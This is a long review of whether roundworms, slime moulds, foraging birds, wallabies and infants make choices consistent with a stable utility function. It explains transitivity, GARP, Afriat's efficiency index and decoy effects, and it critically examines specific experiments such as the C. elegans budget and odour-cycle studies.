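# Whether simple minds and infants have stable, utility-like preferences

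## What a stable utility structure is and how choices can reveal one

In economics, a utility function assigns a number to each option so that a chooser always picks the available option with the highest number. Economists developed the idea to describe human consumers. Biologists and psychologists have since applied it to creatures that cannot report what they want, including foraging birds, laboratory rats, infants and slime moulds. A creature has a utility-like preference structure if one consistent scale accounts for its choices, and that structure is stable if the scale stays the same across time, bodily states and sets of available options. Whether simple minds and infants have such a structure is an empirical question, though the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a test.

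In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Looking at a thing, reaching for it and pressing a lever to get it are all evidence of this disposition, but any of them can mislead. Researchers use the method of revealed preference when they infer a ranking from choices alone, without asking the chooser or examining its internal workings.

### The properties of a ranking

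*Rational Choice Behavior* (Bateson, 2010), an encyclopedia article on animal decisions, explains transitivity with cherries, pears and apples, and fruit can illustrate the other properties too. A child's preferences among fruits are complete if, for every pair, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They would be incomplete if she had neither a preference nor indifference between a cherry and, say, a lychee she had never tasted. Experiments rarely detect incompleteness, because most of them present two options and require the subject to take one. According to *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), forced choice makes every record look complete, whether or not the underlying preferences are.

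A child's preferences are transitive if, when she prefers cherries to pears and pears to apples, she also prefers cherries to apples. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. If cherries score higher than pears, and pears higher than apples, then cherries must score higher than apples. So no utility function can represent the preferences of a child who prefers cherries to pears, pears to apples, and apples to cherries. Conversely, if a complete ranking of a countable set of options is transitive, some scale of numbers reproduces it. Sulis (2025), in *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making*, credits this point to the psychologist Amos Tversky.

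That scale is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the ranking. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for cherry, pear and apple describe the child's preferences as well as scores of 100, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the size of the differences, and establishing it requires more informative choices. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. An experimenter sets the apple at 0 and the cherry at 1, then offers the child either a pear for certain or a gamble that yields a cherry with probability *p* and an apple otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.8, the pear's utility is 0.8, much nearer the cherry's than the apple's. Veit (2024) notes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns utilities only to an agent whose preferences already obey its axioms, including transitivity.

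Two further properties concern how choices change when an option is added. Suppose the child, offered only cherries and pears, takes cherries 60 times in 100 and pears 40 times, so the odds are 3 to 2. The experimenter then adds apples. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between cherries and pears to stay at 3 to 2. Shares of 45, 30 and 25 for cherries, pears and apples would satisfy this, but shares of 55, 20 and 25 would not. Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Shares of 55, 20 and 25 meet it because the shares of cherries and pears both fell. Shares of 66, 14 and 20 violate it because the child now takes cherries more often than before. Researchers call a third option added to produce such shifts a decoy.

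### Consistency, stability and cause

These properties concern whether choices are consistent, meaning that a single scale could have produced them. They don't establish whether that scale persists. A child might rank the fruits consistently on Monday and just as consistently in the reverse order on Friday. Her choices would look contradictory if pooled over the two days, even though she did not contradict herself on either day. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) argues from experiments with starlings that hunger can make a bird's choices look contradictory in the same way.

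Consistency and stability are easy to confuse because tests of consistency compare choices made at different moments, on the assumption that they all come from the same ranking. A failure may therefore mean that the chooser has no coherent ranking, or that its ranking changed between choices. Passing a test within one session is no evidence that the ranking will be the same a month later.

Philosophers have not settled whether preferences are just patterns in behaviour or internal states that help cause it. On the "as if" reading, a utility function summarises a pattern in behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the chooser. This is close to how economists have traditionally used the term, and Bateson stresses that nobody can measure utility independently of what people choose. On the realist reading, something in the chooser, such as a rate of neural firing, represents how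 good an option is, and the choice depends on it. Veit leaves the question open, with some sympathy for Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict it as a rational agent.

Evidence for the realist reading has to come from something other than the choices it is supposed to explain. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, timed how quickly starlings responded to options and found that ranking the options by response time accurately predicted which one the birds preferred when choosing. We would expect this if each option has its own value before the birds compare it with others.

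Inconsistent choices don't refute the realist either. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of 33 people choosing among lotteries. In several regions previously linked to value, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose both with the estimated value of the chosen lottery and with how inconsistent that choice was with the person's other choices. The researchers suggest that the brain computes value noisily, and that large fluctuations produce severe inconsistencies. The evidence is correlational, and they estimated value from the same choices. But their proposal shows that a real internal quantity could drive the choices of someone who fails every consistency test.

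### Budgets and contradictions

Each choice between two items gives little information. A choice made on a budget gives far more, because the chooser takes one bundle of goods over every other bundle within the budget. The budget line is the set of combinations of two goods that use up the budget exactly. The budget can be money, time or effort, so the method can also be used with animals.

Suppose a chooser with a budget of 8 buys 3 oranges at 2 each and 2 apples at 1 each. Then the prices swap, and the chooser buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

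| Bundle | Cost with oranges at 2, apples at 1 | Cost with oranges at 1, apples at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 (chosen) | 7 |
| 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 | 8 (chosen) |

On the first occasion, the chooser could have bought 2 oranges and 3 apples and had 1 left in its budget, enough for a fourth apple. It chose 3 oranges and 2 apples instead, so it liked them at least as much as 2 oranges and 4 apples. If more fruit is better than less, it must therefore have ranked 3 oranges and 2 apples strictly above 2 oranges and 3 apples. The same reasoning gives the opposite ranking on the second occasion, so no utility function that values more of each fruit could have produced both choices.

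The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including indirect ones. A chooser reveals a preference for bundle *x* over bundle *y* if it takes *x* when it could afford *y*, and these preferences can link into chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from *x* to *y*, then *x* did not cost less than the budget when the chooser took *y*. In the example above, the two choices contradict each other directly, but with three or more budgets a contradiction may appear only when the whole chain is checked.

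In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budget lines satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, rising with more of each good and with diminishing returns, ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as everything else the chooser could afford. The function must rise with more of each good because otherwise any set of choices would fit a chooser who is indifferent to everything. Andrews (2026) emphasises in *Revealed Rationality* that, because of the "if and only if", once choices pass, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximisation. Passing does not identify the chooser's utility function, since many different functions will usually fit the same finite set of choices.

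A chooser whose choices fit a utility function may have nothing inside it that resembles one. A creature might always spend half its budget on each fruit. At the first prices it takes 2 oranges and 4 apples, and at the second it takes 4 oranges and 2 apples. Each bundle would have cost 10 at the other prices, which is more than the creature's budget, so its choices satisfy GARP. An economist who assumed that it maximises the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples would predict its purchases perfectly at any prices. But the creature doesn't multiply anything or compare bundles, so only the "as if" reading is true of it.

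People who make many choices almost always contradict themselves somewhere, so researchers measure how far a set of choices falls short of consistency. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. The analyst counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction *e* of the budget, and lowers *e* from 1 until the contradictions disappear. In the worked case, each rejected bundle cost 7 out of a budget of 8. At any *e* above 7/8, both bundles still cost less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 7/8 they cost exactly that much and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.875. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret such a number to mean that there is a well-behaved utility function on which each choice was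 at least as good as any bundle more than 12.5 per cent cheaper.

Many applied papers say instead that such a chooser "wastes" 12.5 per cent of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the chooser could have reached for less money, and no utility function fits the choices, so none can supply that goal. He accepts Polisson and Quah's wording. His other objection matters more for stability. He imagines two shoppers who switch between the same two tastes. One taste leads them to spend nine-tenths of the budget on the first good, and the other leads them to spend nine-tenths on the second. One shopper follows a single taste in nine periods out of ten, while the other alternates every period. Both score 0.8 because the index measures how severe the worst contradiction is, not how often contradictions occur. A high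 score is therefore poor evidence that preferences are stable, and ranking individuals by this index does not rank them by stability.

### When a pass means little

Three options make three pairs. A subject that flips a coin for each pair can produce eight patterns of choice. Six of these match the six possible rankings of the options and the other two are cycles, so a random chooser has a 75 per cent chance of appearing perfectly transitive. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, makes this count and recommends using more options, which quickly lowers that chance. With four options, 24 of the 64 possible patterns are transitive. With five, 120 of 1,024 are, so a random chooser appears transitive less than 12 per cent of the time.

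Budget tests have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. In the fruit example, five bundles of whole fruit use up the budget at each set of prices. A contradiction arises only if the chooser takes at least 3 oranges when oranges are expensive and at least 3 apples when apples are expensive, and only two of the five bundles on each line qualify. Someone picking bundles at random would therefore contradict themselves in 4 cases out of 25 and pass 84 per cent of the time. If the two budget lines did not cross at all, no pair of choices could violate GARP. The power of a test, meaning its chance of catching a chooser who has no coherent ranking, depends on how many budget lines there are and where they cross. Power is therefore the first thing to check in any claim that a simple animal passed, including the claim about the roundworm.

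At the other extreme, a test can have so much power that nobody passes. Kurtz-David and colleagues gave each person 108 budget lines, and none of the 33 people satisfied GARP. They also simulated 25,000 random choosers on the same task. On their version of Afriat's index, which runs from 0 for full consistency up to 1, the median person scored 0.036 and the median random chooser 0.52. The distributions overlapped slightly, since the least consistent person scored 0.22 and the most consistent random chooser 0.18. This comparison is much more informative than the fact that everyone failed. Without one, readers of an experiment on animals or children can't tell how much more consistent the subjects were than random choosers.

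### Choices that vary from trial to trial

An animal offered the same two dishes twice may well choose differently the second time. The axioms don't cover the percentage of times each option is chosen, so anyone who wants to test transitivity on repeated choices must first decide what transitivity implies for those percentages.

When choices vary from trial to trial, the usual standard for consistency is weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that a subject who takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also takes A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the share for A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. If a child takes cherries over pears on 70 per cent of trials and pears over apples on 80 per cent, she satisfies the weak version by taking cherries over apples on at least 50 per cent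 of trials. To satisfy the strong version, she must do so on at least 80 per cent.

Random variation in choices can violate these conditions even when the underlying preferences satisfy them, most simply through sampling error. A subject nearly indifferent among three foods will choose each about half the time when they are offered in pairs, and in small samples the majority choices often form a cycle. Tversky's 1969 demonstration of intransitivity had a version of this problem. He offered eight students ten pairs of gambles twenty times each and reported cycles, but when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985, only one of the violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited the original as proof.

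Their own objection is more fundamental than a statistical one. They describe a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two of three places each time: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time, which clearly violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches next to a different one of the three each day and always picks whichever place is nearer. On each occasion she ranks the places by distance, and that ranking is always transitive.

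They propose testing a different model, in which the chooser may be in various states of mind on various occasions but has a transitive ranking in each. The model implies a constraint on the percentages, known as the triangle inequality. Writing P(AB) for the proportion of choices of A over B, it is

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

For the student's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. A second adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and A over C 70 per cent. His sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce his choices. The more familiar test, weak stochastic transitivity, would pass him and fail her.

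When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to 107 human datasets, each with choices from many participants, 12 fell outside the limits and only 4 did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. They also fault several well-known animal studies for looking for one particular cycle, or for testing each pair separately, when transitivity is a claim about all the pairs together. *Key concepts, mathematical models, and statistical techniques for testing animal behavior rationality* (2021), a later guide for animal researchers by Regenwetter and four co-authors, makes the same criticism. According to its summary, the literature has typically not substantiated its claims that animals are rational or that they are not.

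Sulis thinks this goes too far, and that the wish to save transitivity has begun to resemble a cognitive bias. One of his examples is that he prefers french fries to pasta, except after a week of being served fries at every meal. This is weak evidence because his state has changed, and his preferences could still be transitive at any one time. His better argument is that choosers who weigh several attributes can follow a definite rule that leads to circular preferences, and he constructs one for ice cream using a threshold. In a fruit version, a creature would take the sweeter of two fruits if it could taste a difference, and otherwise the bigger. Suppose fruit A is slightly sweeter than B, and B slightly sweeter than C, with each difference too small to taste, while C is the biggest and A the smallest. The creature takes B over A and C over B, but it takes A over C because the difference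 in sweetness between those two is large enough to taste. It will make the same choices every time, with no noise or change of mind, so its disposition is stable even though no utility function can represent it.

If an animal's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, they are compatible with the animal having had a transitive ranking at each moment. But the mixture model allows that ranking to change completely from one trial to the next, so satisfying the inequality is no evidence that the ranking was stable.

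### Groups

The adviser's cycle is an example of a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described for voters in 1785. Three choosers rank three foods. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three choosers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An experimenter who pooled their choices would report a cycle even though no individual chooser has cyclic preferences.

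Pooling choices across subjects can also hide cycles. Suppose that, in a group of ten animals, four always choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Another four always make the opposite choices, and the last two rank A over B over C. In the pooled choices, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by six to four. The group satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, though eight of its ten members have no ranking. The risk is greatest with subjects who make only a few choices each, as babies do, because the experimenter then has little except the group totals to go on. With social insects, the group itself may be the chooser, and Sulis notes that a colony can make transitive choices even where individual workers might not.

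### Three senses of rationality

Papers in this field often ask whether an animal is "rational", a word with several meanings. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three of them, which Veit sets out. PP-rationality, for philosophy and psychology, means reaching beliefs or decisions by appropriate reasoning. E-rationality, for economics, requires only that choices be consistent enough to count as maximising utility. B-rationality, for biology, means behaving so as to maximise fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants and other copies of its genes that an animal leaves.

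GARP and the transitivity tests measure the economist's kind of rationality. A creature can pass them without reasoning, as the one that spent half its budget on each fruit did. Passing them is also only loosely linked to fitness. Biologists generally assume that selection has equipped animals to maximise some currency they can track over a short period, such as net energy gained per minute, and Bateson notes that an animal maximising such a currency should also choose consistently. But a creature could consistently maximise something that does it no good, and a well-adapted animal need not be consistent. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik and his colleagues, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) conclude from that work that the economic axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

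In a theoretical model reported by the University of Bristol, John McNamara and colleagues assume that the options in front of an animal are a clue to what it will meet next, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. Under those conditions, an inferior option can affect the best choice between two others, and an optimal forager may choose intransitively even if its bodily state doesn't change. Such choices would count against the animal having one fixed scale of value for the foods, but would not be a sign that it forages badly.

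## Roundworms and slime moulds

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It lives in rotting fruit and stems and eats bacteria. Two experiments on its choices seem to contradict each other. In one, worms feeding on two kinds of bacteria never violated GARP in a budget test. In the other, worms crawling towards smells preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

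### Food density as a price

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) ran the budget test in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. The two foods were *Comamonas*, on which worms grow fast, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp held one worm at a time by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying the better food and the other the poorer. The worm's free head swung between the streams, much as it does in crawling. For 12 minutes, electrodes recorded each pump while a camera tracked which stream the mouth was in.

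The researchers treated a worm's pumps as its budget and the number of pumps per bacterium as the price of food. When a stream carries twice as many bacteria, each pump takes in twice as much food, so the price falls by half. Each pump in the chamber draws from only one stream, so the worm has to trade one food off against the other. Worms differ a good deal in how much they pump, so the researchers used the share of pumps in each food instead of the number.

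Suppose the better food has a density of 1 and the poorer food a density of 3. A worm that uses all its pumps on the better food gets 1 unit of it, and a worm that uses them all on the poorer food gets 3 units. These are the two ends of a budget line. A worm that splits its pumps equally gets 0.5 units of the better food and 1.5 of the poorer. Swapping the densities gives a second line, which crosses the first at 0.75 units of each food. A worm's choices on the two lines contradict each other only if, on both lines, it uses more than three-quarters of its pumps on the scarcer food.

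Katzen and colleagues tested 104 worms that had already spent a day with both foods and 99 that had not, then averaged each group's choices at each of seven pairs of densities. Neither set of averages contained a violation. The worms' choices did change with density, and they even did most of their pumping on the poorer food once the better one was dilute enough.

In a separate measurement, with the same food in both streams, consumption fell by about 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. This ratio, the elasticity of demand, was −2.2 for the better food and −1.9 for the poorer. About half of the effect follows from how consumption and price are defined. Consumption is pumps multiplied by density, and price is one divided by density, so a worm that pumped at the same rate at every density would have an elasticity of −1. The rest comes from behaviour, since worms start pumping sooner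 and pump faster in denser food.

To describe the choices between the two foods, the researchers fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

H and M are the amounts eaten of the better and the poorer food. The number β sets the weight on the better food, and ρ sets how easily one food replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the foods are interchangeable at a fixed rate, and a maximiser would normally eat only one of them on each budget line. The worms usually ate both, so fitting their choices requires a lower ρ. The function fits the averages closely, but it has two adjustable numbers and each group has only seven averages.

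It is harder to say what U measures. A worm that maximised its intake of the better food, its total intake or its expected growth would have fed in a single stream at nearly every pair of densities. Katzen and colleagues suggest that worms may benefit from a mixed diet, or may keep sampling in case the other stream improves. It is also possible, they note, that a worm cannot reverse a swing of its head quickly enough to stay on one side. If so, the preference for variety in the fitted function partly reflects how the worm moves its head.

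### Whose choices passed

Each worm met only one pair of densities, because the researchers did not want its choices to change as its gut filled. One choice cannot be inconsistent with itself, so the experiment could not test whether any individual worm was consistent. The consistency appears only in averages, with about 15 worms per data point. Pooling is less worrying for laboratory worms than for people, since the worms are genetically near-identical and grow up in the same conditions. They are therefore probably alike, but that doesn't show that any one of them chooses consistently.

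The test was also easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser who picked shares at random would pass on the seven lines with probability 0.87. On a set of eleven lines that other researchers had used with people, the probability is 0.06. Katzen and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the averages they had and used it to predict what worms would do on the eleven lines, without testing any worms on them. The predictions contained no violations. When the researchers added random error to the predictions, at least 98 per cent of the simulated datasets still passed. But that error was the uncertainty in the group average. With 15 worms per point, individual worms vary nearly four times as much, so the 98 per cent does not apply to a single animal.

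Their best reply is a proof that a rising curve satisfies GARP on any set of budget lines. The curve shows the share of pumps in the better food rising steadily as that food becomes relatively denser. When two budget lines cross, the worm gives the better food a smaller share of its pumps on the line where that food is relatively dilute, and each of those pumps also brings in less of it. The worm therefore eats less of the better food on that line than on the other, whereas a contradiction would require it to eat more. With only two goods, choices that contain no direct contradiction contain no indirect one either.

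I think the proof does answer the worry about power, as far as the average worm is concerned.

But like the creature that split its budget evenly, an animal that simply lingers where food is denser will also pass the test. Katzen and colleagues propose that the worm does roughly this, with its sensory neurons lengthening head swings towards the better side and shortening the others. They respond to the objection that economic theory is too elaborate for a worm by saying that they use it as a litmus test, not as a model of the animal. The test doesn't require the worm to be aware of a budget, or its nervous system to represent the goods in any particular way.

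### Training, dopamine and the search for a value signal

The trained worms had spent 18 to 24 hours as late larvae on a plate with eight patches of each food, while the others had lived on standard laboratory bacteria. Training strengthened the preference for the better food and raised both β and ρ in the fitted function. Each group's average choices fit one scale, but a day's experience changed that scale. Katzen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that newly hatched worms have no preference between these two foods.

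Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many animals need for learning about reward, plays some part in this. Mutant worms that make very little dopamine preferred the better food less strongly than normal worms did, and training had no detectable effect on them. They spent as much time on food as normal worms, so lack of exposure doesn't explain the result. These tests used a small maze, not budget lines, so they bear on how a worm acquires or expresses a preference but not on whether the mutants choose consistently. By the proof above, the mutants' average choices would pass as long as their curve still rose.

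The researchers also looked for an internal quantity that could drive the choices. They recorded from AWC, a pair of smell-sensing neurons, while alternating the two foods every two seconds at the same seven pairs of densities. AWC responded to the switches, but its activity did not track the fitted utility, the worms' preference, or any of many related quantities. Its activity peaked when the two foods were about equally dense. Eleven other pairs of sensory neurons also respond to food, so a value signal may exist elsewhere, or only in the combined activity of many cells.

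### A cycle among three smells

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, tested many more options. They used 28, made up of 27 doses of five odours and two salts, plus a plain buffer solution, which gave 378 pairs. For each pair, they put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with the two options towards the edges. A paralysing agent held the worms where they arrived, and the researchers counted the worms at each option after an hour.

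A single scale predicted most of the results. The researchers gave each option an attraction score by testing it against plain buffer, and the option with the higher score won in over 85 per cent of pairs. Some of the exceptions formed cycles. The researchers adjusted the doses and found a combination that cycled reliably: trimethylthiazole beat isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol beat diacetyl, and diacetyl beat trimethylthiazole.

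Iwanir and colleagues had searched for this combination, so it is evidence that cycles exist but not that they are common. The 28 options make 3,276 sets of three, and they could confidently classify 351 of these from the data. In 243 of the 351, all three options were different substances, and only about seven of those 243 sets (3 per cent) were full cycles. They warn that such percentages depend heavily on the choice of chemicals and the number of repeats.

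A dish of worms could produce a cycle, as Condorcet's voters did, if it contained several types of worm, each with its own fixed ranking. In that case, the minority that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl should have done so again. The researchers retested that minority, and it significantly preferred diacetyl. The retest covered only one of the three pairs, but it is strong evidence against fixed differences between worms as the cause.

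The researchers then spread a weak background of diacetyl through the dish, which made worms less attracted to trimethylthiazole. A moderate background made them avoid it. Trimethylthiazole in the background had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. So trimethylthiazole attracts worms when the alternative is isoamyl alcohol but loses its appeal when the alternative is diacetyl, which is enough to make their preferences circular.

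Much of the effect arises in AWA, a pair of sensory neurons that respond to both odours. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even in clean air, which suggests that the attraction produced by AWA normally outweighs a weak avoidance produced by other neurons. Worms without AWA's receptor for diacetyl stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole even when surrounded by diacetyl. In the recordings, each odour weakened AWA's response to the other, but only the worms' behaviour towards trimethylthiazole changed. This may be because a weaker AWA response to trimethylthiazole exposes the underlying avoidance, while there may be no such avoidance of diacetyl.

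The same interaction produced a decoy effect. When the third option was plain buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, the ratio reversed, although only around 10 per cent of worms chose trimethylthiazole itself. Diacetyl's share rose from a minority to more than half, which violates regularity as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

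These worms are a little like the adviser who always picked the nearer of two meeting places, in that a worm may have a coherent ranking given the smells in the air. But the adviser's location did not depend on which places the student proposed, whereas the options in the dish alter the worm's response. The worm's ranking therefore changes from one set of options to another, even if it is coherent within each set.

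### Why the results are compatible

The worms in the clamp always had the same two foods, and only the densities changed. If the smell of one bacterium altered a worm's attraction to the other, it could do so on every budget line, and the fitted function would include the effect. A budget test with one fixed pair of goods therefore can't detect whether a preference depends on which goods are present. Iwanir and colleagues could test for this because they changed the pairings.

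The studies also used different tasks. Katzen and colleagues measured eating, while Iwanir and colleagues measured approach to pure chemicals, at doses they concede may not be typical of the worm's natural surroundings. Worms that reached a smell got no food there, so a cycle among smells is weak evidence that worms would eat inconsistently. Worms did eat consistently when offered two foods, but this is weak evidence that adding a third would change nothing. Offering worms three species of bacteria in every pairing, and then all together, would connect the two results.

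The papers' data conflict less than their titles do. A single attraction score predicted most of the 378 comparisons, and a rising curve described the feeding choices. One scale is a good approximation for the average worm, but it fails where particular smells interfere with each other.

### Food that takes more effort

Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, asked whether worms also trade food density against effort. They used an antibiotic to make *Comamonas* bacteria grow into long filaments, which are harder to swallow. The filaments had the same nutrient content as normal bacteria, and worms pumped at about the same rate in both. But worms raised on filaments stored less fat, so each pump probably delivered less food. The smell didn't seem to matter, since worms showed no preference in a maze where a paralysing agent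 trapped them at the first patch they reached.

When worms could come and go for an hour, they slightly favoured the normal food over the filaments, the more difficult food, by about 55 to 45. They favoured the filaments by about 58 to 42 when the filaments were twice as dense, and split almost evenly when the filaments were 1.5 times as dense. The near-even split implies that effort reduced the value of the filaments to two-thirds that of the same amount of normal food.

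If the two-thirds figure is a real rate of exchange, it should hold at other densities. Millet and colleagues used it to predict two new pairs of densities at which worms would be indifferent, and they found no significant preference at either. This result suggests more than a ranking, because the prediction depends on how much better one food is than another. Failing to find a preference is weaker evidence than finding one, but the researchers used 120 and 132 plates for these tests, close to the 137 they had used to detect the original 55 to 45 split.

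Worms entered both kinds of patch at similar rates but left the filaments more often. An animal that simply left whenever food came in too slowly could produce the same points of indifference without weighing effort against reward, and the phrase "discounting-like" in the title allows for this. The evidence for a link with dopamine is also limited. Of five mutants with altered dopamine signalling, only one, which lacks a particular dopamine receptor, differed significantly from normal worms. Mutating another gene had abolished the effect of training in the 2023 experiments, but mutants of that gene discounted the filaments about as much as normal worms did.

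### A third food for a slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with millions of nuclei, which can spread over 900 square centimetres. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes it as a mass of tiny units that contract and relax in rhythm. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby and softens that part of the cell, so fluid flows towards the food through a network of tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker, which lets them carry even more.

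Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether a slime mould values each food on its own or only in comparison with others. They offered slime moulds foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. When the slime moulds chose between two foods at a time, their preferences were transitive. But adding a third food changed their preference between the original two. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the better-liked of two foods much more often when the researchers added a third that the slime moulds liked even less. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and, if the favourite's share of all choices rose, it also violates regularity.

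Slime moulds' inconsistent choices don't establish Scientific American's conclusion that they choose by comparing options and assign no intrinsic value to any of them. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, including Latty, 2011) showed that the same kind of inconsistency can arise when the quality of each option is fixed. In its model, commitment to an option fades at a constant rate and grows at a rate that depends on the option's quality and on how much commitment it already has relative to its rivals. For a slime mould, commitment corresponds to the flow through the tubes leading to a food.

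When the overall flow is weak, the model has one stable outcome, in which the best option gets a modest majority or just the largest share. Above a threshold flow, it has several stable outcomes, and a small early lead can lock the system onto a poorer option. The threshold rises with the number of options, so a flow strong enough to cause lock-in between two foods may be too weak to cause it among three. Adding a poor third food can therefore make the best one win more often. The reported slime mould result is in the same direction, and the model produces this effect without changing the value of any food. However, Nicolis and colleagues offered the model as an explanation after the fact and did not fit it to the choices that Latty and Beekman recorded.

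They support it by contrast with *Temnothorax* ants, whose colonies choose a new nest by sending out scouts. A scout that finds a good site leads nestmates there one at a time, so recruitment grows only in proportion to the number of ants already recruiting, which makes the feedback weak. In the model, weak feedback gives a single stable outcome however many options there are, and in experiments, adding a third nest left the colonies' preferences unchanged in some situations. The comparison is rough, because real colonies switch to rapidly carrying nestmates once enough ants have gathered at a site, which is a much stronger feedback, and because choosing a nest is a different task from choosing a food. Still, the model offers a reason unrelated to intelligence why an ant colony might be more consistent than a single cell.

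### Value without neurons

A utility function can summarise the slime mould's choices between two foods, because those choices are transitive. The same function fails when a third food is added. Letting each food's value depend on what else is available could fix this, but then no single scale would cover every set of options.

Rules that don't refer to a scale may describe the cell better. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) placed slime moulds between two strips of small agar blocks, some of which contained oats. When the strips were equally rewarding, the cells explored both equally. When one was considerably richer, they explored briefly and then committed to it. The researchers compared ten possible rules with the recorded movements. In the rule that matched best, the probability of moving in a direction is proportional to the food already found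 there, with the count starting at one on each side. A cell that has found five pieces on the right and two on the left therefore moves right with probability 6/9, or two-thirds. Each move towards a rich strip tends to uncover more food, which makes another move that way more likely. A cell could follow this rule with some trace of its past finds, without judging what oats are worth.

The slime mould could still have an internal quantity that works like value. Its rhythm speeds up in response to nearby food, and if it speeds up more for better foods, the rhythm might measure the quality of each site. The slime mould could then have a stable value for each food and still choose inconsistently, because the feedback in its tubes distorts the outcome. Alternatively, the rhythms at different foods might influence one another, as those in neighbouring parts of the cell are known to do, so that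 a third food changes the response to the first two. Reid describes an experiment that tracked the rhythm at 50 points along a single tube stretched between two foods. Repeating it with and without a third food would help to distinguish these possibilities.

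## Whether an option keeps its value for starlings and other foragers

Animals with brains also change their choices when a third option appears. Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, offered both species two options that differed in the amount of food and in how far the animal had to go into a tube to reach it, then added a third, less attractive option. Both species shifted towards whichever original option the third more closely resembled, which changed the odds between the original two and so violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the jays, that option's share of all choices also rose, which violates regularity.

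Rufous hummingbirds did much the same in an experiment by Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*. One artificial flower held 45 microlitres of a 30 per cent sugar solution and another 15 microlitres of a 40 per cent solution. The birds preferred the larger, weaker solution, and preferred it more strongly when the researchers added a decoy flower with 10 microlitres at 35 per cent. Seven birds violated regularity, six of them by choosing the larger solution more often when the decoy was present. As a group, the birds still ranked the flowers in the same order.

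### A food under a lid

In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) tested free-ranging swamp wallabies in an Australian national park, using foods made from ground rabbit pellets, hay and sugar. In paired tests, the wallabies showed no clear preference between a "target" food with more nitrogen and a "competitor" with more sugar, but they preferred a third food to both. The third food had as much sugar as the target and 2.8 times as much nitrogen.

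The main experiment used 45 plots, each with three containers and a camera. For two days, wallabies could eat all the food. On the third day, the researchers put a mesh lid over the best food at some plots, so wallabies could see and smell it but not eat it. Other plots had only the target, the competitor and an empty container, and others had all three foods with no lid. The plots switched between these treatments over three periods.

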